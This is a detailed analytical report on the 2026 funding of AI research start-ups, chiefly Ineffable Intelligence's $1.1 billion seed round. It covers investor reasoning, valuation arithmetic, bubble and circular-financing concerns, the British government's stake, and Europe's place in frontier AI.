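Ineffable's approach, reinforcement learning from scratch, is at one extreme. AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's company in Paris, works on world models, which could let a robot compare the likely results of several plans before it moves. In LeCun's earlier research at Meta, networks learned such models mostly from video. They reduced each frame to a compact summary and predicted the next summary rather than every pixel of the next frame, because details such as fluttering leaves are unpredictable and seldom matter. LeCun shares Silver's doubts about text, but this method learns from recordings, whereas Silver wants a system whose own actions produce all its data.

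Core Automation works on continual learning. Developers normally fix a language model's parameters before releasing it, because training it further on each new task tends to damage its existing abilities, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A company that solved this could sell a model that learned a job over months, much as a new employee does. Sutton's company, Oak Lab, is interested in the same problem. A language model that kept learning would count as a success, so the work doesn't require starting from zero.

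Recursive Superintelligence wants to build AI that improves itself. In outline, an AI system proposes a change to its own training method, runs an experiment, and keeps the change if the results improve. The improved version then proposes the next change. Progress would accelerate if each version were better at this than the last. Recursive is competing with much larger, established laboratories that are working towards the same goal, and with new companies. One of these, Noeri, cofounded by the Stanford professors Yejin Choi and Carlos Guestrin, raised $110 million for self-improving AI in November (Dina, 2026, *Noeri raises $110m from Menlo and Nvidia for self-improving AI*).

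Thinking Machines has stayed with language models. In July 2026 it released Inkling, a model with 975 billion parameters that anyone can download and modify. The company admits that Inkling is not the best model available and says it built it for businesses to adapt to their own work (Constantin, 2026, *Thinking Machines Inkling*). It is betting that customers will care more about being able to change a model than about having the most capable one.

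Investors can back more than one of these methods. In January 2026 Sequoia, Index Ventures and Google's venture arm all invested in Flapping Airplanes, a San Francisco company working on AI that learns more from less data. Garfinkle lists the deal at $180 million. Three months later Sequoia, Index and Google were all shareholders in Ineffable.

### The investors' reasons

Four of Ineffable's backers published their reasons for investing, but these announcements are partly advertisements. A firm that has just bought shares gains if other people think highly of the company, because investors in the next round will then pay a higher price. A warm announcement also helps the firm win over the next famous founder.

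All four rely on Silver's record. Huang and Lin, of Sequoia, call him "one of the very few people on earth" with the conviction, technical depth and team to expand reinforcement learning in this way. Index Ventures mentions his nearly 300,000 academic citations and several prizes, but says credentials are only part of the story. If so few people could do this work, an investor who wants a share of the idea can't turn to a cheaper founder, so a high price makes some sense, but that scarcity isn't evidence that the idea will work.

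Lightspeed's *Move 37, Ten Years On* (2026) puts more weight on the direction of Silver's research. The title refers to a move that experts would have dismissed but that helped AlphaGo win a game against Lee Sedol. Lightspeed describes Silver as having steadily removed human knowledge from AI systems over his career, with Ineffable as the next step. It leaves out AlphaStar and counts AlphaProof as part of the progression, although both systems relied on human data. Lightspeed also expects the companies that build language models to keep producing "enormous value", but it wants to own part of a "second frontier" as well.

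Huang and Lin call the investment "genuinely contrarian", but only the science is, because the round was popular with investors. At least a dozen took part, including Google, Nvidia and the British government, after what the press described as fierce competition. Sriramagiri and colleagues, of EQT Ventures, also list the Wellcome Trust, a British charitable foundation that funds health research, which other sources had not named. An unpopular idea can be a bargain because few investors bid for it, but many bid for this one, so the price probably already included much of its promise.

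Ineffable's method is unlike the rest of the field's, so if language models stopped improving, most AI companies would suffer but Ineffable might not. An investor who already owns shares in several AI companies could sensibly buy shares in Ineffable as protection. That protection would be weaker in a general financial panic, when investors would stop funding labs of every kind and a company without revenue would be in trouble as soon as its cash ran low.

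Lightspeed cites Silver's staff as further evidence, saying, "Founding teams and researchers do not gather around speculative bets." But researchers often do join speculative companies. At a company that has raised $1.1 billion, they get a salary and some shares, and can probably return to a large laboratory if it fails. The people Silver has hired know the field far better than most investors, so their decision to join is some evidence in the company's favour, but they are risking a few years of work rather than a billion dollars.

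None of the four announcements really explains why the plan should work now, years after language models overtook reinforcement learning. Possible reasons are that a dollar buys much more computing than it did when AlphaGo Zero was learning Go in 2017, and that simulators of physics, robots and software have improved. Both make it cheaper to produce the experience that Silver's method learns from. But they also help his competitors, and cheaper experience doesn't determine what the reward should be.

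### How likely success has to be

Most investments in a venture capital fund return little, and one or two very large successes make up for the rest. An investor can therefore think that Ineffable will probably fail and still want the shares, provided success would be valuable enough.

Suppose success means a company worth $1 trillion and anything else leaves the shares worthless. The investors put in $1.1 billion for about 21.6 per cent. Ineffable will need more money before it reaches that size, and each new round will dilute their stake. Four rounds that each sell a fifth of the company would leave them with roughly 40 per cent of their original share, or about 8.6 per cent of the company. That would be worth $86 billion, or 78 times what they paid.

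A bet that pays 78 times the stake breaks even if it wins once in 78 attempts, or about 1.3 per cent of the time. The general formula is

p = m × V ÷ (d × S)

where p is the necessary chance of success, V is the $5.1 billion post-money valuation, S is the company's value if it succeeds, d is the fraction of their original share that the investors keep, and m is the multiple of their money they want back on average. Breaking even means that m is 1. For an expected return of three times the money, the chance has to be about 3.8 per cent, or one in 26.

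| Value if it succeeds | Fraction of original share kept | Chance needed to break even | Chance needed to triple the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 trillion | 40% | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| $1 trillion | 80% | 0.6% | 1.9% |
| $1 trillion | 40% | 1.3% | 3.8% |
| $1 trillion | 20% | 2.6% | 7.7% |
| $500 billion | 40% | 2.6% | 7.7% |
| $100 billion | 40% | 12.8% | 38.3% |
| $100 billion | 20% | 25.5% | 76.5% |

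Ineffable's value if it succeeds matters most, because it is the least certain number. Halving it doubles the chance of success that investors need to justify the price. If Ineffable can realistically become a $100 billion company at best, which would still be an enormous success by ordinary standards, investors need a higher chance of success than most people would give an untested scientific idea.

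A trillion-dollar valuation is now plausible for an AI company. Dominguez and Tottman (2026), in *Anthropic’s $81.3B IPO, Nvidia rejects Huang’s return, OpenAI launches GPT-6.2*, put Anthropic's initial public offering, its first sale of shares on the stock market, at $81.3 billion. If those shares were a tenth of the company, the whole would be worth $813 billion. But Anthropic built its value on language models and paying customers, and its success doesn't improve the odds for a company that has neither.

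To be worth a trillion dollars, Ineffable would also have to keep a good part of the value of its discoveries. A trillion-dollar company valued at 25 times annual profit earns $40 billion a year. The price of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023, according to Unusual Ventures figures in *Sierra Hits a $30B Valuation, Nvidia Backs 48 AI Neolabs* (Dominguez, 2026). If that continued, a laboratory with a remarkable system might have only a year or two to charge high prices before others offered something similar. A new drug or material would be easier to protect because a company can patent it.

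The simple formula leaves out time, which also matters. Tripling the money over five years is a return of about 25 per cent a year, but over ten years it is less than 12 per cent, which would be a poor return for this much risk. To earn 25 per cent a year for ten years, an investor would need to get back 9.3 times the money, which would require a success chance of about 12 per cent.

Investors could recover some of their money even if Ineffable fails, because a larger company might buy it for its staff. If they hold preferred shares, they would also be repaid before Silver. If there is a 30 per cent chance of a sale that returns exactly what they paid, the chance of a trillion-dollar success they need to break even falls from 1.3 to 0.9 per cent. For a threefold return, it falls only from 3.8 to 3.4 per cent. Investors in later rounds often insist on being paid first, though, which would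 weaken this protection.

So the price is absurd only if the chance of success is below about one per cent or the prize is much smaller than a trillion dollars. But the calculation supports the investment less than it seems to, because nobody can reliably tell a 4 per cent chance from a 0.4 per cent chance for an experiment that no one has tried. On average, investors would triple their money at 4 per cent and lose more than two-thirds of it at 0.4 per cent. The same reasoning could also justify almost any price, since an investor could defend a $51 billion valuation by imagining a $10 trillion company.

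### The sceptics' case

A bubble usually means a market where buyers pay high prices mainly because they expect somebody else to pay more later. A bubble is hard to prove while it lasts, but a sceptic can name the kinds of evidence that would normally support a price and point out that they are missing.

Ineffable Intelligence had no product, revenue or public roadmap when it raised its seed round, according to The Next Web's *Sequoia and Nvidia back AlphaGo creator David Silver’s Ineffable Intelligence*. It had a thesis and a famous founder, whose record investors valued at a billion dollars "on conviction alone". Rojas (2026), in *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff*, describes another company with no product that raised $1 billion in nine months, at a valuation of $6 billion. Rojas argues that venture firms no longer base valuations on current products.

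When a company has no revenue, its price depends on how many rich firms want the same founder. In an auction for something of unknown value, the bidder with the highest estimate tends to win, and that estimate is usually too high. Economists call this the winner's curse. A careful bidder offers less to allow for it, but a venture firm that always did so would miss the famous founders, and with them the rare successes its business depends on.

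The supply of money pushes prices the same way. Three firms took 48.1 per cent of all American venture fundraising in the first half of 2026, according to an essay on the growth of venture firms that Dominguez summarises. A firm with $5 billion to invest would have to back more than 1,600 companies if it invested the median American seed round of $3 million in each. It needs to invest hundreds of millions at a time, and neolabs are among the few new companies that can spend that much, because computing is so expensive. Some of the demand for shares in companies like Ineffable may therefore come from the size of the funds, regardless of the prospects of the science.

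Crunchbase found that more than 40 per cent of seed and Series A money went into rounds of at least $100 million, which points to the same concentration. However, Garfinkle reported this on 30 January, so the figure covers less than a month, and a few large deals can easily distort it. Three that Garfinkle mentions, by Humans&, Ricursive Intelligence and the brain-computer interface company Merge Labs, came to just over $1 billion in total.

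Garfinkle worries that no funding figure seems surprising any more, so that "the only thing that could feel shocking is a crash". This feeling doesn't mean a crash will follow, but the number of startup funding rounds has fallen quickly before. Carta, the share registry firm, counted 1,612 Series A rounds in 2022 and 808 in 2023, according to figures cited in Dominguez's newsletter. Ineffable has enough cash to survive a bad year, but the calculation above depends on later investors continuing to pay for its computing on tolerable terms. In a bad market they might refuse, or take so large a share that the seed investors kept far less than 40 per cent.

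### Money that returns as sales

Garfinkle also complains that AI companies are "investing in and selling to one another". Sceptics call this circular financing. Ineffable is a small example, since it rents Nvidia's chips from Google, and Nvidia and Google both own part of it.

A supplier can afford to pay more for shares in an AI laboratory than an ordinary investor can, because some of the money may come back as sales. For example, a chipmaker might invest $250 million in a laboratory, which spends the money on computing from a cloud company. The cloud company then uses $100 million of it to buy chips that cost the chipmaker $30 million to make. The chipmaker earns $70 million in profit on the chips, so it would break even if its shares in the laboratory were worth only $180 million. Its sales also look like evidence of strong demand for AI, although part of the money was its own.

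*Nvidia equity investments hit $99bn in two years* (Dina, 2026) reports that Nvidia held $99 billion of shares in other companies by September 2026, fourteen times as much as a year before. About half was in private companies, many of which buy its chips. Nvidia had also risked more than $170 billion on "neoclouds", companies that rent out AI chips, according to the technology news site The Information, cited in *Huang* (Dina, 2026). The two figures may overlap, so adding them could count some money twice. If AI spending fell sharply, Nvidia would lose customers and its investments would lose value at the same time.

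Sceptics see strategic motives in the smaller investments too. Butcher (2026), in *Jensen’s Paris, London, Berlin tour is hoovering up useful startups... for Nvidia*, notes how neatly Nvidia's British and French investments fit its own plans. That reading also suits its investment in Safe Superintelligence, the company Ilya Sutskever cofounded after leaving OpenAI, which gave Nvidia access to the laboratory's "closely guarded research" (Evertiq, *Nvidia to invest $5B in startup, accesses its ‘closely guarded research’*, 2026). An investor who receives something besides shares will pay more than the shares are worth, so the price will mislead outsiders who use it to value the company.

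Jensen Huang, Nvidia's cofounder, replies that demand for neoclouds is "off the charts". But Nvidia sells the chips, and orders that it helped pay for would also count as demand, so his remark can't settle the matter.

A better reply is that suppliers in many industries help customers to buy from them. Carmakers lend money to people who buy their cars, and nobody minds as long as the buyers can repay. The arrangement is sound if people outside the circle eventually pay to use the AI. The argument about the $70 million profit also holds only if the laboratory would not have bought the chips without the chipmaker's investment. Ineffable was raising about a billion dollars mainly to pay for computing, and most of the world's AI training runs on Nvidia's chips. It would very likely have rented them whoever its shareholders were, and in that case Nvidia gained nothing extra by overpaying.

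The charge of circular financing also applies less to Ineffable's valuation than to some others. Sequoia and Lightspeed led the round, and neither sells chips. Nvidia's reported $250 million would be less than a quarter of the money, although Google's contribution is unknown. Nvidia also hardly needs the business. Its sales passed $200 billion in its last financial year, so even the whole $1.1 billion, if spent on its chips, would have added only about 0.5%. Circular financing seems to be a real weakness of the AI market as a whole, but a poor explanation for Ineffable's $4 billion valuation before the round.

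Ineffable has no customers, so all the money it spends comes from investors. If losses at much larger companies forced Nvidia and Google to stop investing, Ineffable would find it harder to raise a second round, even if its research were going well.

### What had happened by December 2026

Thinking Machines has the most to show. A year after its seed round, it had a model that businesses could use. Accel, an existing investor, was in talks to lead a round at a valuation of at least $40 billion before the new money, according to The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions*. That is more than three times its $12 billion valuation in July 2025. On paper, the deal would roughly triple the seed investors' money, less any dilution since their investment.

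However, much of the new money would come from a supplier. Dina (2026) reported in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* that Thinking Machines was in talks in September to raise $5–6 billion, about half of it from Nvidia. The round was still being prepared in November. If Accel negotiates the price and other investors accept it, the new valuation will be some evidence of what the company is worth to investors who don't sell chips. It will be weaker evidence if the price depends on Nvidia's half.

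About a third of the company's team has also left, some of them for Meta, according to Statsenko in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*, an article on the Russian business site RB.ru. This is an awkward precedent for what Index called "the ultimate people bet". Silver could hire his team because researchers leave even DeepMind. They can leave Ineffable as easily, and owning shares in the company doesn't let investors keep them there.

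Safe Superintelligence (SSI) rose from a reported $5 billion valuation in its seed round to a reported $30 billion without releasing a product. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reported that Nvidia took a substantial stake in July 2026, which SSI said would let it increase its computing tenfold within 12 months. A month later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that SSI had raised $7 billion and might be close to its first launch, but no launch seems to have followed.

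| Company | Seed valuation | Latest valuation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | $5bn, reported | $30bn, reported | None |
| Thinking Machines | $12bn | At least $40bn before new money, in talks | Inkling, a language model |
| Ineffable | $5.1bn | No new round | None |

These increases are weaker evidence for either side than they seem, because prices rise both when investors have found valuable companies early and when there is a bubble. Revenue from customers outside the industry, or results that other scientists could check, would be better evidence. Thinking Machines does have a product, Inkling, but it admits that the model is not the best, and it has more to do to justify $40 billion. Inkling is also a language model, so even great success for Thinking Machines would not show whether AI can learn without human data.

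Investors are still funding new AI labs. Noeri's round closed in November, and Radical Ventures led a $1.2 billion round in December for Discovery Loop, which had already hired 43 people, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*, a news aggregator that credits the Financial Times. AMI Labs, Core Automation and Recursive Superintelligence are too young for anyone to judge their methods by results. There has been no wave of closures, which would have been strong evidence for the sceptics.

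The history of Inflection AI suggests what failure might look like. Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind cofounder, helped start the company in 2022, and it raised $1.3 billion in 2023 at a valuation of about $4 billion. Less than a year later, Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of the staff and paid Inflection about $650 million, largely to license its technology. The investors reportedly got back slightly more than they had put in. Ineffable's backers could hope for something similar, since Silver and his team would be valuable to a larger lab. But Inflection had a working language model to license. If reinforcement learning from scratch fails, Ineffable may have only its people to offer, and a larger lab could hire them without paying the shareholders.

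## The British government's investment and the objections to it

Two investors owned by the British state, the British Business Bank and the Sovereign AI Fund, took minority stakes in Ineffable's $1.1 billion round. The bank invested $20 million. The Sovereign AI Fund, a government venture fund that had opened eleven days before the announcement, will not disclose how much it invested. The law firm Ashurst advised both.

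### Two public investors in one round

The British Business Bank, whose job is to help smaller businesses raise money, bought its shares in Ineffable through British Patient Capital, a commercial subsidiary named for investors who can wait many years for a return. The Bank had made nine AI investments in the previous 12 months, including one in the self-driving car company Wayve. George Mills, an investment director there, gave a political reason for investing in Ineffable as well as a commercial one, saying the Bank wanted to help "strategically important businesses to scale and stay in the UK". The Bank's announcement ends with a disclaimer that the deal does not mean the Bank or the government endorses Ineffable, although ministers had praised the company warmly.

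The Sovereign AI Fund has £500 million and invests only in AI. According to Sovereign AI's *From investment to sovereignty* (2026), the fund invests up to £10 million in early-stage companies on market terms, alongside private investors. It also offers help that private firms cannot, such as free time on public supercomputers, visa decisions within one working day and a route to government contracts. *From investment to sovereignty* lists Ineffable among the companies the fund supports with supercomputer access and visas.

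The computing would be a large gift to most start-ups, but it is small for Ineffable. The fund offers each company up to a million GPU hours, enough to run 114 chips for a year. A single cabinet of the kind Ineffable rents from Google holds 72 chips. At an assumed price of $3 an hour, the allowance would be worth $3 million, or 0.3 per cent of the round. Ineffable has also made Google its exclusive infrastructure partner, so it might not use the public machines. The visas could matter more, because the fund pays for the first ten and Ineffable had only 20 people in October.

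In a written answer of May 2026, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, described how the fund chooses companies (Parallel Parliament, *Sovereign AI Fund*, 2026). Ministers set the fund's mission, budget and appetite for risk. An investment committee, chaired by the fund's managing partner, picks the companies, up to a set limit. The shares go to British Technology Investments Ltd, a company the government already owned. Narayan was describing how the fund would work from then on, and did not say who had approved the Ineffable deal in April.

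The fund's first investment was in Callosum, whose software runs AI programs across different kinds of chip. Its second was in Ineffable, and its third was in Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company that grew out of DeepMind. The UK government says six more start-ups received supercomputer time: Prima Mente, Cosine, Cursive, Doubleword, Twig Bio and Odyssey. In November the fund and the Bank invested together again, in the chip designer Fractile. That round was worth more than £500 million and valued Fractile at over £5 billion, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026).

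Having two state investors in one company is a little untidy. Shortly before the fund opened, Ed Vaizey, a former minister, called it "a great idea" but wanted the government's AI initiatives to be better coordinated. In *How many government AI initiatives is too many?* (Vaizey, 2026), he recalled failing years earlier to get two departments to merge their overlapping digital agencies.

### How much of the company the state owns

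The Bank's $20 million is about 1.8 per cent of the round. At the $5.1 billion post-money valuation, it implies a stake of about 0.39 per cent in the company.

The figure for the fund's share is a guess. The fund, Sovereign AI, says it typically invests £1–10 million, but an April version of its mission page, *Building Britain's AI Future*, put the upper limit at £20 million. The table uses an exchange rate of $1.35 to the pound.

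| Assumed investment by the fund | Total public money | Share of the round | Share of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1m | $21.4m | 1.9% | 0.42% |
| £10m | $33.5m | 3.0% | 0.66% |
| £20m | $47.0m | 4.3% | 0.92% |

The fund would have had to invest about £23 million for the two public investors to own one per cent between them.

The fund says it has not disclosed how much it invested because such figures are commercially sensitive and most venture funds keep them private. That explanation is less convincing because the Bank published its own figure for the same deal. The valuation and the size of the round are also public, so it is hard to see what a competitor could learn from the fund's figure. The fund may have a better reason for withholding it, since each new founder could point to the largest published amount and ask for the same.

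The size of the fund's investment may not stay secret, because Ineffable's first shareholder list should show how many shares each public investor holds. Anyone could then work out the fund's investment from the Bank's $20 million, provided both paid the same price per share. For example, if British Patient Capital held 2 million shares for the Bank and British Technology Investments held 1.35 million for the fund, the fund would have invested 1.35 ÷ 2 × $20 million, or $13.5 million.

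### What the government hopes to gain

Ministers want leading founders to build their companies in Britain. Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, said the investment showed the government was determined that Britain should be an "AI maker" and not just an "AI taker". Joséphine Kant, the fund's head of ventures, said founders with Silver's level of ambition should "never have to choose between it and their home".

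The worry has some basis. According to EMEA Finance's *The UK government bets big on AI*, fewer than half of Britain's top AI academics stay in the country, and many founders leave for the United States once their companies reach a certain size. If Ineffable succeeds in London, it will train researchers who may start their own companies nearby. Ineffable is itself an example, since most of Silver's staff learned their trade at DeepMind.

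The government also expects a financial return. In a March answer published by Parallel Parliament, Narayan argued that owning shares gives Britain "a stake in the technologies shaping our future" and protects people from economic shocks. The idea is that if AI shifts income from workers to the owners of AI companies, the public should be among those owners.

A stake this small could offer very little of that protection. Suppose the two public investors own 0.66 per cent, later rounds dilute this to 40 per cent of its original size, and Ineffable becomes a trillion-dollar company. The state's shares would then be worth about $2.6 billion, a superb return on $33.5 million. The fund's share alone, about $1.1 billion, would exceed its entire budget. Divided among some 69 million people, however, the state's total would be a one-time sum of about £28 each.

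Taxes could bring in far more than the state's shares. If a trillion-dollar Ineffable made $40 billion a year and Britain taxed all of it at 25 per cent, the Treasury would collect $10 billion a year. Even if the company moved nine-tenths of the profit elsewhere, the tax on the rest would add up to more than the value of the shares within three years. Where Ineffable ends up therefore matters much more to the Treasury than whether the state owns a small stake, and the government's best argument for the investment is that it helps to keep the company in Britain.

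### Would Silver have stayed anyway?

The usual argument for public investment in start-ups is that they lack private money. Travers Smith's *Britain's Sovereign AI Bet* traces the government's thinking to the economist Mariana Mazzucato, who argued for public funding to support young companies through the "Valley of Death", the period when an idea costs money but cannot yet attract investors. Ineffable never had this problem. By 17 February, two months before the fund opened, it was reportedly negotiating for about $1 billion, and investors were said to be competing for a place.

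The round grew by about $100 million between February and April. Even if all the public money, assumed to be $33.5 million, was part of that increase, it would account for only a third of the growth. The company could almost certainly have found another buyer for the shares.

Even without the state's help, Silver had strong reasons to be in London. His university post was there, and so were many of the DeepMind researchers he wanted to hire. Sequoia's partners flew to him. No public evidence suggests that he considered moving or that any investor asked him to.

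The dates don't quite settle the question. Computer Weekly's *Government funds self-learning AI company* reports that the government announced the Sovereign AI Unit, which runs the fund and is chaired by the venture capitalist James Wise, in November 2025, so its staff could have been talking to Silver long before the official launch. Early promises about visas or planning might have reassured him, though neither side has mentioned any.

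A defender could support the deal even if the money changed nothing in April, because the state gets shares in return, which it wouldn't with a grant. If the price was fair, taxpayers lose nothing on average and may gain a contact inside an important company. But investors and sceptics disagree about whether the price was fair. Gaffney, speaking for the fund to EMEA Finance, was confident that its investments would pay off overall because the AI sector is growing so fast. However, fast growth doesn't make shares a good buy if their price already reflects it.

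The money could also have gone to smaller companies. An investment of £10 million is 2 per cent of the fund and would cover four seed rounds at the American median of $3 million. Companies of that size are much more likely than Ineffable to fail, shrink or move abroad because they lack one investor. The fund's supercomputer time would also matter more to a small company, since it could determine whether a start-up with a few hundred thousand pounds can train a model at all.

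Still, investing in Silver let the fund announce, when it was less than two weeks old, that it had joined Sequoia and Nvidia in Europe's largest seed round. That probably made other founders take it more seriously, and in April the fund may have benefited more from the deal than Ineffable did.

### What the state could prevent

Shares worth less than one per cent of a company carry almost no voting power. Under British company law, a shareholder acting alone needs more than 25 per cent of the votes to block the most important resolutions, such as a change to the company's constitution. If Silver is the owner listed on the register with at least 75 per cent, he could have passed such resolutions without anyone else's support.

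A small investor can still have strong rights if the company agrees to them in a contract. For example, the British government has a special share in the engine maker Rolls-Royce that protects the company from foreign control. Lawyers wondered whether the new fund would ask for something similar. When the fund launched, the London law firm Bristows noted that its terms were unclear and that other national funds often want companies to commit to keeping their research in the country.

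Tom Darling, who runs the campaign group The New Contract, wrote in the New Statesman article *Who owns the future?* that the government "attached no conditions to these investments", so it could not stop the companies from moving abroad or selling themselves to a technology giant. He based this on replies to the group's freedom of information requests. He also reported that more than a third of the companies the fund had backed were American-owned. His findings cover the fund's companies as a group, and he doesn't discuss Ineffable's contract. Darling campaigns for more public control of technology, but his claim about conditions is consistent with the fund's promise to invest on market terms, and no minister has announced a condition on the Ineffable deal.

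The fund's promise to invest on market terms explains much of the problem. It protects taxpayers from paying more than a private investor would and makes the fund attractive to founders with other offers. But private investors don't usually demand that a company stay in Britain, and a fund that did would have to offer something in exchange, perhaps a higher price. The government had little bargaining power because Silver could have turned it down and sold the shares to somebody else.

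In June, a peer asked what ministers would do to keep companies headquartered in Britain once they were ready to grow, according to *Sovereign AI Fund* (2026), Westminster Brief's transcript of the exchange. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, the minister, talked about public computing, government purchasing and special zones for AI data centres. These might persuade a company to stay but would not require it to. Another peer feared that Britain was relying too much on "the powerful tech bros of America". Lloyd replied that sovereignty meant having the "capability, access and influence" the country needs. The International Trade Administration, an American government agency, quotes the British view as "about leverage, not control".

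The government also has a separate power, under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, to review deals that give someone control of a company. Ministers can block a deal or set conditions if they find a risk to national security. Buyers of companies in some sensitive fields must notify the government in advance. According to Russell-Cooke, another law firm, this duty covers AI companies whose work is used for identifying or tracking people or objects, for advanced robotics or for cyber security. An agent that learns in simulated worlds might not fall under any of these at first, but ministers can also review deals that don't require notification. Darling is therefore too gloomy about a sale, though right that the shares themselves don't prevent one.

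| Event | Known right from the state's shares | Other powers |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign company buys control of Ineffable | None | Ministers can block the deal on security grounds |
| Ineffable moves its headquarters or staff abroad | None | Very limited, unless a transfer of technology raises security concerns |
| The government wants to use the superlearner | None | It can buy access, like any customer |

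The Act doesn't help if the company fails to make money for Britain, because lost tax revenue and jobs aren't a threat to national security. It would also be awkward to use if a rival hired Silver's team without buying the company, as Microsoft did when it hired most of Inflection's staff.

The fund has a "right of first refusal" on future investments in some of the start-ups that received supercomputer time. This normally lets the fund buy shares on the terms another investor has offered before the company accepts that offer. It would help the state own more of a promising company, but it wouldn't stop the company from moving or give the state a veto. The government has not said that it has such a right over Ineffable.

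The government also hasn't announced any claim on Ineffable's computers or on what they produce. The fund's purchasing scheme would be a better way to get one. Companies can win contracts of up to £5 million to develop AI for the government, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government announces backing of British AI companies under new sovereign fund* (2026). They keep ownership of their inventions, but the government expects to retain the right to use what it paid them to develop. A £5 million contract could therefore give the government more access to a company's technology than £10 million of its shares would. Ineffable has nothing to sell yet, so any such contract would come later.

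Many of the other investors are American, and Sequoia and Lightspeed set the price. If Ineffable succeeds, they will gain far more than the British public will from its shares. But a British resident appears to own most of the company, and foreign investors are paying for nearly all of an experiment in London. Dependence on American suppliers is a more serious problem. Ineffable rents American chips from an American cloud company, and Darling notes that American export controls briefly cut off users worldwide from Anthropic's best models in 2026. Similar controls on advanced chips or cloud services could stop Ineffable's work, whoever owned its shares.

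Ineffable avoids an argument about copyright that affects the fund's other investments, because a company that keeps to Silver's plan would have little use for copyrighted work. A peer asked Lloyd to promise that public money would not support companies that train AI abroad on copyrighted British work without a licence. She said only that companies must obey the applicable British law.

### DeepMind's sale to Google

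The obvious precedent for Ineffable is Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind for a reported £400 million. In *Post DeepMind, UK public capital backs a new technology strategy*, Simnett (2026) described the British state as now "stepping directly into the arena" with investments such as this one.

People who regret the sale of DeepMind say Britain gave up its best chance of owning a leading AI company. Google has controlled DeepMind's research and kept the profits from it. In 2023 it merged DeepMind with its Google Brain group, and the combined organisation builds Gemini, which underlies much of Google's business. A British DeepMind might by now have been worth hundreds of times what Google paid.

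Without the sale to Google, DeepMind might also have run out of money. It had almost no revenue, and Google gave it computers and years of funding that British investors were not offering. The laboratory stayed in London. AlphaGo and AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, both came after the sale, and two DeepMind researchers received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold. Without those years at Google, Silver probably would not have had the record or the colleagues that allowed him to raise $1.1 billion.

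The government fund's strategy calls DeepMind and the chip designer Arm "standout successes", but also says that too many British companies have had to raise capital abroad. DeepMind itself took foreign money and sold itself to an American company. The Japanese group SoftBank bought Arm in 2016, and Arm later listed its shares in New York. Calling both companies successes implies that a company can benefit Britain under foreign ownership, but if their sales are a warning, the state needs a way to stop the next one.

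If the government had owned 0.66 per cent of DeepMind in 2014, a stake like the one it has in Ineffable, it would have received about £2.6 million when Google bought the company and had no further share in its growth. It could not have outvoted the founders, who wanted to sell. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 has changed Britain's position much more than such a stake would, because ministers can now examine a purchase like Google's whether or not the state owns any shares.

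### How anyone could tell if it worked

Narayan has said that the government will judge the fund by whether it helps important AI companies grow and remain in Britain, attracts private capital and strengthens the wider industry. In the same answer, published by Parallel Parliament, he also promised monitoring and the usual controls on public money. These aims are sensible, but Ineffable would do well on most of these measures even if the government's investment had made no difference. If $33.5 million of the round was public money, private investors put in about $32 for every public dollar. An official could cite that ratio as evidence that the fund attracted private capital, but the private investors came in before the government did.

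To show that its investment made a difference, the government needs evidence of what would have happened without it. Silver could say whether he had an offer that depended on moving abroad, or whether another investor joined because the government did. His account would be useful, but he has good reason to speak well of a shareholder. Records of the practical help would be more reliable. If several of Ineffable's researchers came to London on the fund's visas after turning down jobs in California, that would be a real achievement for the fund, and it would have cost far less than the fund's shares in the company.

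The supercomputer scheme would allow a fairer test of the fund as a whole. Its assessors judge applicants on criteria such as technical quality and how much computing they need. After three or four years, researchers could check whether companies that narrowly won computing time were more likely to still be growing in Britain than companies that narrowly missed it. Six winners are too few for this comparison, so it would take several rounds of awards. Researchers would also learn little about rich companies like Ineffable, which could have bought the computing themselves.

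Ineffable's next large funding round will reveal more than the seed round about whether Ineffable will stay in Britain. The company will then need more money than British investors are likely to have, and a new lead investor may want it to move closer to California. If it stays, it will still be hard to know whether the state's help was the reason. If it leaves while the two public investors still hold shares, the investment will have failed to achieve what ministers most wanted, even if the shares make a profit.

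## What the round shows about Europe's place in frontier AI

In the spring of 2026, AMI Labs in Paris and Ineffable in London each raised more than $1 billion in a seed round, less than seven weeks apart. The hopeful reading is that leading researchers no longer have to move to California to raise that much. Ashish Patel, a managing director at the investment bank Houlihan Lokey, took this view in February, when the terms were known only from press reports. He told Dharampal-Hornby that the deal was more evidence that Britain and Europe "can produce globally significant companies". Banks like his earn fees by helping companies raise capital, which gave him some reason to be optimistic.

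A skeptical view of the same deal is that Europe supplies the people and depends on the United States for nearly everything else. Two American firms led the round, Ineffable rents American chips from an American cloud company, and most of its senior staff came from a Google-owned laboratory. AMI's founder, Yann LeCun, spent years at Meta.

### A billion dollars beside the American laboratories

The table compares Ineffable's $1.1 billion with some of the largest sums in AI in 2026, using an exchange rate of $1.17 to the euro.

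| Money | Date | Amount | Ineffable's round as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's largest round | March 2026 | $122bn | 0.9% |
| Anthropic's largest private round | May 2026 | $65bn | 1.7% |
| Anthropic's stock market listing and private placement | November 2026 | $107.3bn | 1.0% |
| Planned capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta | 2026 | up to $740bn | 0.15% |
| Mistral's latest round | September 2026 | €3bn (about $3.5bn) | 31% |

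Some of the American figures are a little high. OpenAI (2026) describes its $122 billion as "committed capital", but Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reports that $35 billion of it depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone. Without that $35 billion, Ineffable's round rises to 1.3 per cent of OpenAI's. The $65 billion that Anthropic (2026) announced includes $15 billion that cloud companies had promised earlier, according to Quartz (2026). The figure for Anthropic's listing, from Stanciuc's *Anthropic raises $107.3bn in the biggest IPO ever* (2026), combines $81.3 billion from the public offering with $26 billion from seven companies that bought shares privately.

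The capital spending figure is the sum of the four companies' plans, as Fortune reported them in October, and includes spending on things other than AI. At that rate, the companies spend $1.1 billion about every 13 hours.

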